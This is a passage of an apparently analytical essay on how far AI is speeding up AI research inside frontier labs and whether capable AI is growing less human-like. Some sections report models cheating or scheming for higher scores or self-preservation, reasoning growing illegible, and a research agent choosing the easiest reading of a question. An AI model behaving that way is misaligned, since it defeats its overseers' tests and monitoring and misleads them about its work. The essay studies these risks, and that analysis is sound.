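Even the eightfold figure may be too high. AI can use more lines of code to do the same thing. In a METR trial in early 2025, programmers added an estimated 1.2 to 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. People also ask AI for things they wouldn't have bothered to write by hand, such as a web page for looking at long-running AI agents, one of Kwa's examples from METR. Allowing for such problems, he estimates the effect of coding tools on Anthropic's researchers at about 2.5x.

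Cotra adds another step because AI also improves when companies train it with more computing power, and faster researchers don't affect that part. If better methods accounted for half of past progress, they would have to improve three times as fast to double the total. If labour and computing power are equally important to research, tripling that rate takes nine times the labour, since the rate grows with the square root of labour. The table below uses the same assumptions.

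| Speed-up of researchers' work | Speed-up in improving methods | Speed-up of overall progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3x | 1.14x | 1.07x |
| 2.5x | 1.58x | 1.29x |
| 4x | 2x | 1.5x |
| 6x | 2.45x | 1.72x |
| 9x | 3x | 2x |
| 12x | 3.46x | 2.23x |

These figures apply to the start of an acceleration. Faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so researchers then need a bigger speed-up to maintain the new pace. Cotra guesses that doubling overall progress would now take a speed-up of about 10x, though she stresses it could be substantially more or less.

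Even before this adjustment, researchers would have to work about six times as fast for AI to contribute the roughly 1.7x in METR's assessment. Kwa's estimate is much lower, at 2.5x. It covers only coding and uses figures from the spring, and Anthropic had better models by October, but the gap is still large and needs explaining.

### What researchers would give up

The evidence for speed-ups as large as sixfold comes from researchers' own estimates. Anthropic's employees answered informal Slack polls by choosing an emoji. In October, their average answer was that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. Cotra notes that this is surprisingly close to the tenfold figure she had worked out, but METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

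METR has good reason to be wary, because programmers in its early 2025 trial thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. Anthropic's researchers have more practice with AI, so they may judge its effect on their speed better. But METR (2026) had already concluded in May that an earlier Anthropic staff survey was poor evidence, partly because of its sample size and how it framed the questions.

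Tadepalli first accepted METR's findings and explained them with a 7x speed-up. He then calculated that, with a speed-up that large, Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers, or 91% of its computing power for experiments, than give up its best models. He doubts that Anthropic's researchers would agree.

One can reproduce his figures from Greenblatt's formula by assuming that making everyone *k* times as fast is worth as much as having *k*² times as many people. A 7x speed-up is then worth 49 times the staff, so the company could keep 1/49 of them, or about 2%, and do equally well. It is also worth 7^(0.55/0.45) ≈ 10.8 times the computing power, of which the company could keep about 9%. The same calculation for other speed-ups gives:

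| Speed-up of researchers' work | Share of researchers worth giving up for it | Share of computing power worth giving up for it |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3x | 41% | 27% |
| 2.5x | 84% | 67% |
| 7x | 98% | 91% |
| 12x | 99% | 95% |

OpenAI asked its own researchers this kind of question, and they estimated that a typical researcher would give up 30% of the team's computing power, or 40% of its headcount, to use frontier AI instead of the older GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculates that this implies a speed-up of about 1.3x, which would speed up overall progress by only 10–12%. He expects the true effect to be larger, but not by much.

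The two companies' figures are not directly comparable, because OpenAI's question leaves out whatever help GPT-5.2 already gave. Losing 98% of the staff may also be less absurd than it sounds. Cotra describes a 10x speed-up as putting every researcher in a bubble where ten days pass for each day outside, and she thinks Anthropic probably couldn't have achieved as much by hiring any number of people. Anyone who accepts that description should also accept the trade. Still, OpenAI's question is better than a poll about multiples, because it asks people to compare AI with something whose value they know. The 12x figure should get very little weight until Anthropic's researchers have answered a similar question.

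### Computing power for experiments

METR ruled out faster growth in computing power for training but, as Tadepalli points out, not for experiments. In Greenblatt's model, if computing power for experiments grew at twice its usual rate, overall progress would be 1.24 times as fast with no extra help from AI.

He thinks it very probably grew faster than usual, because a company whose researchers can test more ideas has good reason to give them more computing power. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to set up, and that with AI they try far more ideas.

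A follow-up, *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026), assumes that Anthropic increased its computing power for research in proportion to the speed-up from AI. The exponents in Greenblatt's formula then attribute 55% of the credit to AI and 45% to computing power, which splits METR's 80% into 44 percentage points for AI and 36 for computing power. AI's own contribution to a doubling falls from 1.74x to 2^0.44 ≈ 1.36x.

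This assumes that computing power costs the same however much researchers use, which is unlikely because the company has to buy more chips or take them from training and customers. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of the post, reports that AI's share gets back to 80% only if the cost rises about 2.5 times with every doubling in use. Tadepalli also argues that a company as concerned with computing power as Anthropic would not have taken a year to move it where it was most useful.

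Part of this disagreement is about what counts as a cause. If Anthropic added computing power because AI had given its researchers more to test, neither part of the gain would have happened without AI. METR's 80% and Tadepalli's 44% could then both fairly describe the past year, but they would still lead to different forecasts, because a better model can speed up every researcher at once, while more experiments need more chips. METR saw no significant shortage of computing power for experiments over the next twelve months. Tadepalli agrees, but only because he thinks Anthropic can keep adding more.

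### Google DeepMind

In October, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of the company's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of the changes. DeepMind's internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate, though a new model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend. DeepMind attributed this to more computing power and organisational investment.

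But Tadepalli thinks DeepMind has largely caught up. Six months earlier, its public models were far behind Anthropic's Mythos Preview, but two newer ones, Gemini Carbon and Gemini Neon, have done extremely well on benchmarks. He has not seen a good explanation of how DeepMind could catch up if better internal models gave its rivals such an advantage. He accepts that DeepMind's internal models are probably still behind.

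DeepMind's explanation of Argon's score suggests that the company caught up by spending more. It could do that even if AI helps its rivals a lot, so the comparison is better evidence against a runaway lead than against METR's estimate. DeepMind also measured its progress with a different index and over a different period.

In a more recent interview, published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, The News International reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The difference from the company's October statement might reflect changes since then, or an executive speaking more loosely than in a technical report. Both statements could also be true of the same work, since DeepMind might need more and more help from AI to keep up a steady pace if discoveries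 are getting harder.

### Choosing experiments

Faster coding makes research taste more important. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tested one part of research taste, the choice of experiments. The model under test designed experiments for eight open-ended AI research problems and interpreted the results. A fixed coding agent carried out the experiments, to separate skill at choosing experiments from skill at coding. Each attempt ended after 40 hours of computing on an H100, a powerful AI chip, or 120 hours of real time, whichever came first.

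For comparison, Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each problem, and used the best attempt on each. Claude Opus 5.5 needed 2.3 times less computing power than the best human attempts to reach the same score, at about a thirtieth of the average cost of a human attempt. The confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so the advantage could be slight or more than fourfold. The efficiency of the leading models had been doubling every 14 months, but since December 2025 it has doubled about every three months.

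If a 2.3x advantage carried over to a company's own research, it would be like having 2.3 times as much computing power for experiments. By Greenblatt's formula, research would then be 2.3^0.45 ≈ 1.45 times as fast as with the human experts choosing. The ends of the confidence interval give about 1.1x and 1.9x.

However, the models' final scores kept improving at about the old rate, doubling every 14.6 months. One possible explanation is that scores level off as an attempt goes on. Near that plateau, a small improvement in score can be equivalent to a large increase in computing power. If so, the recent progress would reduce the computing power that research needs without making its results much better.

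Sherburn also gave the models their problems, whereas human researchers have to find problems worth solving. Like METR's estimate, the result is strongest for work with a clear measure of success. It shows that AI can help with more than writing code, but the rejected papers in the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues are a reason not to assume that its help extends to a whole research project.

### Measurements that would settle the question

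Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes some measurements and publishes figures for how much of the company's R&D is done by AI, how well people oversee its AI agents and how it divides its computing power. The company plans to let independent evaluators from several organisations monitor such figures from inside. Monthly records of the computing power used for experiments, going back to 2024, would directly test Tadepalli's main objection. If that computing power grew no faster than before, METR's 80% would look much stronger. Outsiders would need to check those records, and so far they haven't. Partway through METR's assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it split its computing power between capabilities and safety.

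Anthropic's surveys would be more useful if the company asked its researchers what they would give up, as OpenAI did, and asked them to compare the best model with an older one and with no AI. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* calls on the company to publish its exact questions and how long people spend answering.

An experiment would be better still, but trials are getting harder to run because programmers are increasingly reluctant to work without AI. METR (2026) also struggled to measure the time people spent on a task when they had several AI agents working at once. A company could avoid the first problem by giving its newest model to randomly chosen teams a month before the others, then having the research judged by people who don't know which teams had it. This would measure only what the newest model adds, but the company could repeat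 it with every model.

The pace of progress over the next year will also be informative if the tests are hard enough. Anthropic's models already do so well on many of the tests in its index that further improvement is hard to detect. METR (2026) also warns that benchmarks tend to cover tasks that are easy to grade, so new ones should include more open-ended work. If AI is the main cause of the acceleration, progress should speed up further as better models are used in the research, unless discoveries get harder at least as quickly. If the pace settles at about twice the old one while Anthropic keeps adding computing power, or falls back when Anthropic stops adding it, Tadepalli's explanation will look more plausible than METR's.

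## Whether capable AI is growing more or less like human minds

Faster research would bring TED-AI sooner, but it would not guarantee an encounter with AI unlike human minds. If AI became as good as top experts by thinking much as they do, people would simply gain many excellent colleagues. How likely that is depends partly on how companies train AI. They first train it to imitate human writing and then reward it for results, and this second step may make it less human-like.

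### Imitation and reward

During pretraining, a language model predicts the next word in an enormous quantity of text, most of which humans wrote. A training program compares each prediction with the real next word and adjusts the model to make that word more likely. To predict the text well, the model has to learn human mistakes and habits as much as human knowledge. For example, if most people get a puzzle wrong in the same way, the model has to predict that wrong answer.

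Companies then use reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The model writes out its reasoning and gives an answer, a program marks the answer right or wrong, and training makes the reasoning that preceded right answers more likely. If nobody marks the reasoning, nothing in this process keeps it close to human writing.

Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, define a measure of how far a model has moved from human language. For each prompt, they add up the following quantity over every text the model could produce, then average over prompts:

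*P*(text) × ln[*P*(text) / π(text)].

Here *P* is the probability that a person would write the text, π is the probability that the model would, and a "text" includes both the reasoning and the answer. Suppose a step of reasoning has only two wordings, an ordinary one that people use 90% of the time and an odd one they use 10% of the time, and both lead to the right answer.

| How often the model uses the ordinary wording | Drift from human language | Reward |
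|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0 | 1 |
| 50% | 0.37 | 1 |
| 10% | 1.76 | 1 |
| 0.1% | 5.89 | 1 |

As the ordinary wording disappears, the drift grows without limit but the reward stays the same. If the model were learning from human examples, its error would grow by exactly as much as the drift, and training would pull it back. Sullivan and Koller prove more generally that imitating a fixed set of examples limits how far a model can drift, while rewarding right answers does not.

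This shows what can happen in reinforcement learning, but it may not be typical. Other research suggests that reinforcement learning favours solutions close to what the model already does. Sullivan and Koller therefore expect drift mainly on tasks that are new to the model, where it has to discover new behaviour. Companies need to train on such tasks if they want AI to do things it can't do yet.

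They also prove that limiting drift limits the reward a model can achieve, and conclude that companies will have to accept more and more drift. This result is less worrying than it sounds, because their measure covers answers as well as reasoning. People sometimes get sums wrong, so a model that never made such mistakes would have infinite drift by this measure, even if it explained every step in plain English.

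Rewards can also make a model more human-like. *When AI Says It Feels* (2026) describes using reinforcement learning, with a language model as the judge, to make models behave more like people and then less like them. But a model can learn to get high scores from a judge without doing what the researchers want. *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026) reports that this happened when a judge scored a model's attempts to continue human conversations. Training the model directly on what people had said next worked better, and human raters preferred the results.

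### Behaviour in experiments

The most impressive evidence that AI can behave like people comes from a model called Centaur, which the cognitive scientist Marcel Binz and many colleagues presented in Nature in 2025. They trained a language model further on transcripts of psychology experiments with about 60,000 participants, to predict what each person would do next. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, later tested Centaur on experiments outside its training set. It predicted people's responses better than an ordinary base model did, by an average effect size of 0.28, with a standard error of 0.10. (An effect size is a difference between averages divided by the typical spread of scores. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.)

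Centaur also reproduces some of the differences between people. In the two-step task, a participant picks one of two options, each of which usually leads to its own second choice but occasionally leads to the other's. A participant who wins after one of these rare switches should pick the opposite option next time, because it usually leads to the winning choice. Many people repeat their previous pick instead. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) notes that Centaur's simulated participants divide into those who plan this way and those who repeat, much as real participants do.

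The same paper objects that Centaur has no explicit mechanism for working out which first option is better. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) calls Centaur a model of behaviour without cognition, and adds that the same method would probably fit any data with regular patterns, human or not. *Zenons Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality* (2026) disputes that Centaur covers human thought in general. Centaur can only handle an experiment after someone has described it in words.

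These are good objections to treating Centaur as a theory of the human mind. They show that similar behaviour reveals little about what produces it, though they don't show that Centaur's behaviour is unlike ours. Centaur is also human-like because its developers set out to make it so, whereas most companies are trying to build useful assistants.

Binz and colleagues tested what that does to a model. They assembled a larger collection, Psych-201, with nearly 26 million responses from 208,021 people, and used it to compare base models, which have only been through pretraining, with the finished versions. They looked at three families of openly available models. Post-training, the stage that turns a base model into an assistant, almost always made people's responses harder for the model to predict. The average effect was 0.11 for models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 for those trained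 to reason. In the Qwen family, the gap for instruction-following models has widened with each generation:

| Generation | Gap between base model and assistant (effect size) |
|---|---|
| Qwen2 | 0.02 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.04 |
| Qwen3 | 0.13 |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.16 |

Greater consistency alone doesn't explain the gap between assistants and people, who often answer differently from one day to the next. If it did, an assistant's most likely answer would still match the human one as often as before, but it matched less often. The gap was largest in experiments on language and on reasoning. Binz and colleagues suggest that base models pick up human biases and rules of thumb from text, and that training for correct answers then overwrites them.

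These effects are small, and the base models are becoming more human-like, so assistants can move closer to people even as the gap widens. If a new base model gained 0.2 in likeness and the gap grew by 0.1, the assistant would still be closer to people than its predecessor. The study also leaves out the most capable models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which have probably had far more reinforcement learning than most of the models it covers.

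### Jagged abilities

An AI's pattern of abilities can look inhuman even when its individual answers don't. Current systems prove famous theorems, for example, but Patel still can't use GPT-6 as his video editor.

In *The space of minds*, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy attributes this to what shapes each kind of mind. Animals have to cope with many dangers, and failing at any one can be fatal, so evolution favours general competence. A language model faces no such penalty for failing to count the letters in "strawberry". Its strengths depend on what its training data covered and what its developers rewarded. In a review of 2025, which hsu.cy (2025) quotes, Karpathy adds that abilities "spike" around subjects where a computer can check the answers.

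Karpathy calls language models ghosts, in contrast to animals. The term comes from an earlier post of his, which lnebres quotes at length in *speaking with ghosts*. In that post, he describes the models as "imperfect replicas" distilled from humanity's documents. He considers them our first contact with non-animal intelligence, though a confusing one because they have absorbed so much from us. He thinks they could become more or less like animals. In an interview quoted by Simon Willison, he says developers should make them somewhat more animal-like.

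Karpathy is right that the pressures are very different, but different pressures can produce similar results. Octopuses and humans evolved their eyes separately, and both ended up with a lens that focuses light on a retina. If only certain ways of doing science work well, evolution and reinforcement learning might both lead to them.

Jagged abilities are better evidence about today's systems than about later ones. In *The Problem* (2024), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that warns about superintelligence, predicts that weak AI will have a strange mix of subhuman and superhuman skills, and that strong AI will then fall well outside the human range. TED-AI, by definition, would have hardly any of the weaknesses that make current systems look odd. It could still be far better at some things than at others, but people find it harder to judge how strange a mind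 is when they never see it fail.

### Internal workings

A neural network turns each input into a long list of numbers, called a representation. Researchers can compare two networks by checking whether they treat the same things as similar. In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. It holds that networks become more alike in this respect as they grow, even if one learns from text and another from pictures, because they are all modelling the same world.

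In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found that common ways of measuring similarity favour large networks. Large networks tend to represent each input as a longer list of numbers, which can raise the score even when two representations are unrelated. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer networks give 144 pairs, while two 48-layer networks give 2,304, so the larger networks have more chances of a high score by luck.

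To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the data, for example by pairing pictures with the wrong captions, to see how high the scores could get by chance. After the correction, most of the apparent convergence in overall structure disappeared. The networks still shared significantly more close neighbours than chance would predict, although the distances between those neighbours did not match. If there are 1,001 items and each has ten nearest neighbours, two unrelated networks should share 1% of those neighbours on average.

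Researchers still disagree about whether neural networks are converging overall, and in what sense. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, show that correcting for the choice of the best layer can alone remove the trend, so overall convergence remains an open question. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) distinguishes agreement about relations from agreement about distances, and favours relations as what converges. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "already overwhelming" and extends it to the human brain, but concedes that there is no agreement on what the networks are converging towards.

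Even if networks came to represent the world in exactly the same way, that would be rather weak evidence that they think like people. An alien scientist who had studied Earth would also judge wolves to be more similar to dogs than to teapots. An AI that represented the world as we do would be easier to talk to, but it could still reason about the world differently.

Direct comparisons with people are more relevant. *Human-like Cognitive Generalization for Large Models via Brain-in-the-loop Supervision* (2025) describes THINGS, a collection of 4.7 million judgements about 1,854 objects. The 12,340 participants looked at pictures of three objects at a time and picked the odd one out. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) used the representations inside a language model, LLaMA3-70B, to predict these choices. Because people disagree, even a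 perfect predictor would be right only about 68% of the time. The model's predictions were less accurate than that, but they did reflect human ideas of similarity, even though the people had seen pictures and the model had learned from text.

How human a model's concepts look can depend heavily on the test. *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023) compared three ways of measuring which concepts a model treats as similar. The table shows how much of the variation in human results each method explained.

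| Test given to the model | Human feature lists | Human odd-one-out choices | Human similarity ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking lists of features | 89% | 78% | 89% |
| Picking the odd one out | 82% | 80% | 69% |
| Rating how similar two things are | 32% | 14% | 51% |

People's concepts stayed much the same across the tests. The model looked very human on the first two tests and much less so on the third. Newer models may be more consistent, but a humanlike result on one test does not show that a model organises its concepts as we do.

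In *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), Anthropic researchers identified some of the steps Claude 3.5 Haiku took to add 36 and 59. One route through the network estimated the size of the answer, while another worked out its last digit. If the estimate is between 88 and 97, for example, and the last digit is 5, the answer must be 95. But when the researchers asked Claude how it had done the sum, it described the school method of adding the units and carrying the one.

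Anthropic suggests that this mismatch arises because Claude learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people had written, but had to learn to do arithmetic internally without such guidance. Pretraining can therefore give a model human-like explanations while the model develops its own methods.

This is the clearest published example of a model reaching a familiar answer in an unfamiliar way, but it is a mild one, because people also estimate and give inaccurate accounts of how they reached a conclusion. Other results from the same research look more human. When Claude had to write a line that rhymed with "grab it", the concept of a rabbit was active before the line began. When the researchers suppressed that concept, the new line ended in "habit". The model also used some of the same internal features for "small" and "opposite" in English, French and Chinese. The proportion of features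 it shared between languages was more than twice that of a smaller model.

Claude 3.5 Haiku is now an old model, and Anthropic's method captured only a fraction of its computation, even on short prompts. Researchers needed a few hours to understand what the model did on a prompt of a few dozen words. These studies show that language models use both familiar and unfamiliar methods, but not which kind is becoming more common.

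### How models write out their reasoning

Written reasoning is easier to track over time, and in some recent models it has become strange. Users have noticed a mild form in Claude's style, and some have built translators for "Claudish". Sullivan and Koller give the example "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land", which means only owners can merge. The stranger cases are in reasoning that users don't normally see. When METR evaluated GPT-5, it found passages that made no sense to a human reader. An OpenAI model considering whether to cheat on a test kept repeating "they parted illusions".

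Such passages may still be useful. Sullivan and Koller cite a 2025 study by Jose, in which removing the illegible parts of a model's reasoning made it perform considerably worse. They also describe DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a Chinese model that mixed English and Chinese as it reasoned. When its developers penalised the mixing, the reasoning became more readable but the results got worse. Mixing languages is hardly alien, though, since bilingual people often do it.

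To test whether rewards cause such changes, Sullivan and Koller trained small models on school maths problems. Some copies learned from worked solutions and others only from rewards for right answers. The researchers then gave three other models the beginning of each piece of reasoning, without the question, and had them predict its final answer.

| Model | Accuracy before training | After imitation | After rewards | Legibility with rewards compared with imitation |
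|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 8% | 32% | 23% | −0.24 |
| Gemma | 3% | 24% | 12% | −0.17 |
| Qwen | 61% | 63% | 79% | +0.02 |

A negative number in the last column means that reasoning learned from rewards was harder to follow. This was true of Llama and Gemma, which had to learn the task almost from scratch, but not of Qwen, which could already do most of it. The difference remained when Sullivan and Koller compared versions with similar accuracy. Separate copies of Llama and Gemma also became harder for each other to follow, so each copy seems to have developed its own quirks.

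This fits the theory that new tasks cause drift, but the evidence comes from only three very small models and one set of problems. The readers were AI models, which may be confused by different things than people are. The drift was much milder than the worst examples from large models.

Written reasoning can make a model look either more or less human than it is, so a change in the style of that reasoning is only modest evidence of a change in how the model works. A mathematician's private notes can be unreadable to anyone else, even though the mathematician's mind is human. In the addition example, the model used an unusual method but gave an ordinary explanation.

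### Aims

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who lead MIRI, make the strongest claims about how unlike human minds AI will be in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In a December 2025 talk, Carlsmith sums up their starting point as the claim that current methods will produce AI with "a complex tangle of strange alien drives".

The argument begins with the fact that rewards depend on behaviour. Suppose a company rewards a model for writing programs that pass a set of tests. A model with the goal of writing good programs would do well, but so would one with the goal of making the tests pass by any means, or one that had some other goal and found that passing tests helped achieve it. Training rewards these goals equally as long as they lead to the same results. They may lead to different behaviour later, when the model has options it never had in training. Evolution provides a precedent.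 It favoured people who left many descendants, but it did so through a desire for sex, and people now use contraception to have sex without having children.

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that human text makes human concepts more prominent in an AI's thinking, but write in *If AIs are trained on human data*, on their book's website, that "this doesn't help much". They compare it to asking monkeys at typewriters for only the first act of *Hamlet* instead of all of Shakespeare, which is vastly easier and still hopeless. They also argue, in *Won't LLMs be like the humans in the data they're trained on?*, that a model can predict what an angry person will write without being angry. They contrast the model with an actress playing an angry character, who has at least been angry at some point in her life.

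The actress analogy is a good reason not to infer a model's aims from its manner, and Carlsmith's remark about human costumes makes a similar point. The monkey analogy is less convincing, because monkeys type at random, whereas training starts from a model that already knows what kindness and honesty are and adjusts it towards behaviour that people approve of. The dispute is over how often this produces the intended aim. Matthew Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that the book offers little of the evidence one would expect from its title. They are not neutral either, because they run a company whose work, they say, critics accuse of endangering the world.

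Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was speaking for himself, replies in more detail that our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness, so evolution could not make them want it, whereas a language model has concepts of the things its developers want it to value. He also points to experiments in which models trained to write bad code then behaved badly in general, as if they had taken on the character of someone who would write such code. This behaviour is odd, but it draws on human ideas about character. And although some models have schemed to get higher scores or to preserve themselves, he had not seen any model reasoning that it should take over because it wanted a world worthless to humans.

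He still finds alien aims plausible, because AI systems are built so differently from people and already behave strangely in some situations. Karpathy's account suggests what such aims might look like, without mentioning takeover. Evolution gave animals drives for survival, status and reproduction, while companies select models that complete tasks and win users' approval. People want approval too, but they rarely want it from everyone, and family, hunger and fear of death compete with it.

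Hardly any experiments measure aims directly. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) comes fairly close, because people and models chose for themselves which goals to pursue while learning a game. Every model differed more from its closest human match than people typically differed from theirs. When the researchers encouraged step-by-step reasoning, the models' learning scores rose above human level, but some of Gemini 2.5 Pro's choices looked less human, as it worked through the goals in regular cycles more often than people did.

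Picking goals in a game is very different from having lasting aims of one's own, and the study compared models with people only once, so it can't show a trend. Researchers could repeat it with each new generation of models, as Binz and colleagues did for behaviour. They would also need to test situations far from anything in training, because that is where aims unlike human ones should become visible.

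Carlsmith disagrees with Yudkowsky and Soares mainly over how much damage such aims would do. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, the essay behind his talk, he argues that developers don't need to build AI that pursues its own long-term goals as hard as it can. He compares an imperfect AI to a program that labels pictures. Someone can doctor a photo of a gorilla so that the program labels it a school bus, a mistake no person would make, but the program still labels ordinary photos correctly. An AI whose aims were foreign in this way could likewise behave like a conscientious colleague almost all the time.

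## Whether people would notice, and how to forecast the encounter itself

If an AI behaved like a conscientious colleague almost all the time, its users might never see it as anything else. Better tests could help, but one philosophical argument seems to imply that no test could ever show that a mind is radically unlike ours.

### The limits of translation

Davidson (1974), in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, examined the popular idea that different cultures or scientific eras organise experience with different systems of concepts. He assumed that people have different systems only if they cannot translate each other's languages, and asked whether we could make sense of a language that we couldn't translate at all.

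We need to know roughly what a stranger believes to work out what their sentences mean, but we need to understand the sentences to find out what they believe. Davidson thought the only way to start is to assume that the stranger agrees with us about most things. Suppose a friend with good eyesight watches a ketch sail past and calls it a yawl, which is a similar kind of boat. He is probably using the word differently rather than mistaking the boat. We can work this out because we share so many other beliefs with him. If we shared no beliefs with a stranger, we would have no grounds for calling their noises a language.

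An interpreter would not help. Suppose we can translate Saturnian, and a Saturnian tells us that he is translating Plutonian, which we can't follow at all. Davidson points out that we would have to wonder whether we had understood the Saturnian. The same doubt would arise if an older AI offered to explain a newer AI's thoughts, which no human could follow.

This is a strong argument against recognising a wholly unlike mind by what it says, but Davidson's case against recognising a partly unlike one is weaker. He accepts that we can make sense of local failures when most of a translation works, yet concludes that we could never be in a position to judge that someone's concepts or beliefs were radically different from ours. When a speaker rejects a sentence that we accept, nothing forces us to decide whether the speaker has different concepts or a different opinion. *In defence of a Dogma*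 (2004) replies that Davidson equivocates, and that alternative systems of concepts could exist even if we could translate every language.

Even if Davidson is right, people could still have such an encounter. They could notice a difference without being able to tell whether it lies in concepts or in opinions. They can also study a system's inner workings and its pattern of abilities without translating anything, and a computer-checked proof is evidence of skill even if the system can't explain it. A model trained on human writing also starts out sharing many beliefs with us.

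Ludwig Wittgenstein remarked in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) that if a lion could talk, we could not understand him. Just before this, he describes visiting a country with very strange traditions, where a visitor can master the language and still not understand the people, because they don't share a way of life. But the visitor still knows that the people are foreign, and we would hardly mistake a talking lion for a human.

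A lion that had learned to talk from our books would be harder to recognise, because it might say just what a person would say. Davidson imagines ordering someone to stop using words for thoughts and feelings and to use physiological terms instead. The new words might serve the same purpose as the old ones, so neither changing the vocabulary nor keeping it would show whether the concepts had changed. We can only tell whether an AI means what we mean by a word from how it uses the word across many cases, as with the yawl.

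People could also overlook a mind's capability because its achievements don't interest them. *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (2026) considers an AI that pursues whatever mathematics it finds important, which might bore human mathematicians. Even if a proof checker confirmed every theorem, we might fail to see how capable the system was. The search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI) has a similar limitation. In Scientific American's *Can Artificial Intelligence Help Find Alien Intelligence?*, the astronomer Jill Tarter points out that SETI looks for detectable technology, such as radio transmissions, rather than intelligence itself.

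### Who would meet it first

The first people to use a very capable new system will probably be the staff of the company that built it. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Internal Deployments* (2025) covers a survey that asked companies whether outside safety tests come before or after a model goes into broad internal use. Answers ranged from before to after, so at some companies much of the staff may be using a model before outside testers have finished testing it.

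Testers and selected customers usually come next. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* found several cases in the first five months of 2026 in which companies released a model only to chosen organisations. miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* reports that companies have not disclosed how long testers had with many models, and that the version testers see may differ meaningfully from the public one.

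To study a model's inner workings directly, researchers also need its weights, the numbers that training produces. The leading companies keep theirs private. Since January 2026, the best models with public weights have been about four months behind the best private ones, according to Epoch AI. If a private model first spends six weeks in internal use, as Mythos Preview did, independent researchers have to wait about five and a half months from the start of that use before they can study the inner workings of an equally capable model. That model might also think differently from the private one.

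*Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of what the first people to encounter such an AI might see. It describes tests of Aletheia, a mathematical research agent based on an internal version of Google DeepMind's Gemini. One problem was to calculate quantities called eigenweights, which three mathematicians had worked out only in some cases. Aletheia found an elegant general method without any human help, using techniques from a field those mathematicians did not know.

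Its record on a collection of 700 open problems from the mathematician Paul Erdős was much less impressive. Human experts were able to mark 200 of its answers as right or wrong:

| Verdict | Answers |
|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 |
| Correct only under an unintended reading of the question | 50 |
| Correct answer to the intended question | 13 |

When a question was ambiguous, Aletheia tended to choose the interpretation that was easiest to answer. Feng and colleagues think such systems differ significantly from human scientists, because they know less about any one subject than a specialist does but know about more subjects than any human does.

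Early users of a stronger system might likewise see some astonishing answers among many more failures, as OpenAI did in October. People would dismiss such a system if they saw only its failures and might be overawed if they saw only its successes. Feng and colleagues add that in many areas of mathematics, only a handful of people can judge a result. Everyone else would have to rely on what these people and the company chose to publish, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

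### No single day

Mowshowitz finds it useful to speak of a point after which recursive self-improvement has clearly begun, though he doesn't expect it to begin at a precise time. The same could be true of an encounter. People might agree in 2030 that it had happened by 2029 without being able to name the month.

Tests could help date the encounter, but they stop working once systems get too good for them. Globaia's *Interactive Artificial Intelligence Observatory* puts the leading 50% time horizon at about 17 hours in April 2026, and notes that METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. If the horizon kept doubling every 129 days, the rate Globaia gives, it would go from 16 to 64 hours in under nine months, but METR's current tasks could not confirm it.

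OpenAI and Microsoft have tried to define in a contract when AGI arrives. For years, their agreement said that Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, which is too vague to settle a dispute over money. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) describes documents, reported in 2024, under which AGI would instead count as achieved only when OpenAI's systems could generate about $100 billion in profits for its early investors.

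In October 2025 OpenAI said that an independent panel of experts would check any declaration of AGI. Six months later, OpenAI (2026) announced that its payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", which Willison takes to mean that the AGI clause no longer applies. OpenAI said it wanted a simpler and more predictable agreement, so the change doesn't prove that the panel would have failed. But the panel never had to rule on anything, so it set no precedent for deciding when AGI has arrived, let alone when an encounter has.

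### A scale for claims of contact

SETI researchers have prepared for disputed claims much more thoroughly. They adopted their first protocols for a possible detection in 1989, and *SETI Post-Detection Protocols* (2025) describes the latest revision. The current protocols recommend checking a signal with other SETI groups before announcing it, as *K2-18b Does Not Meet The Standards of Evidence For Life* (2025) notes.

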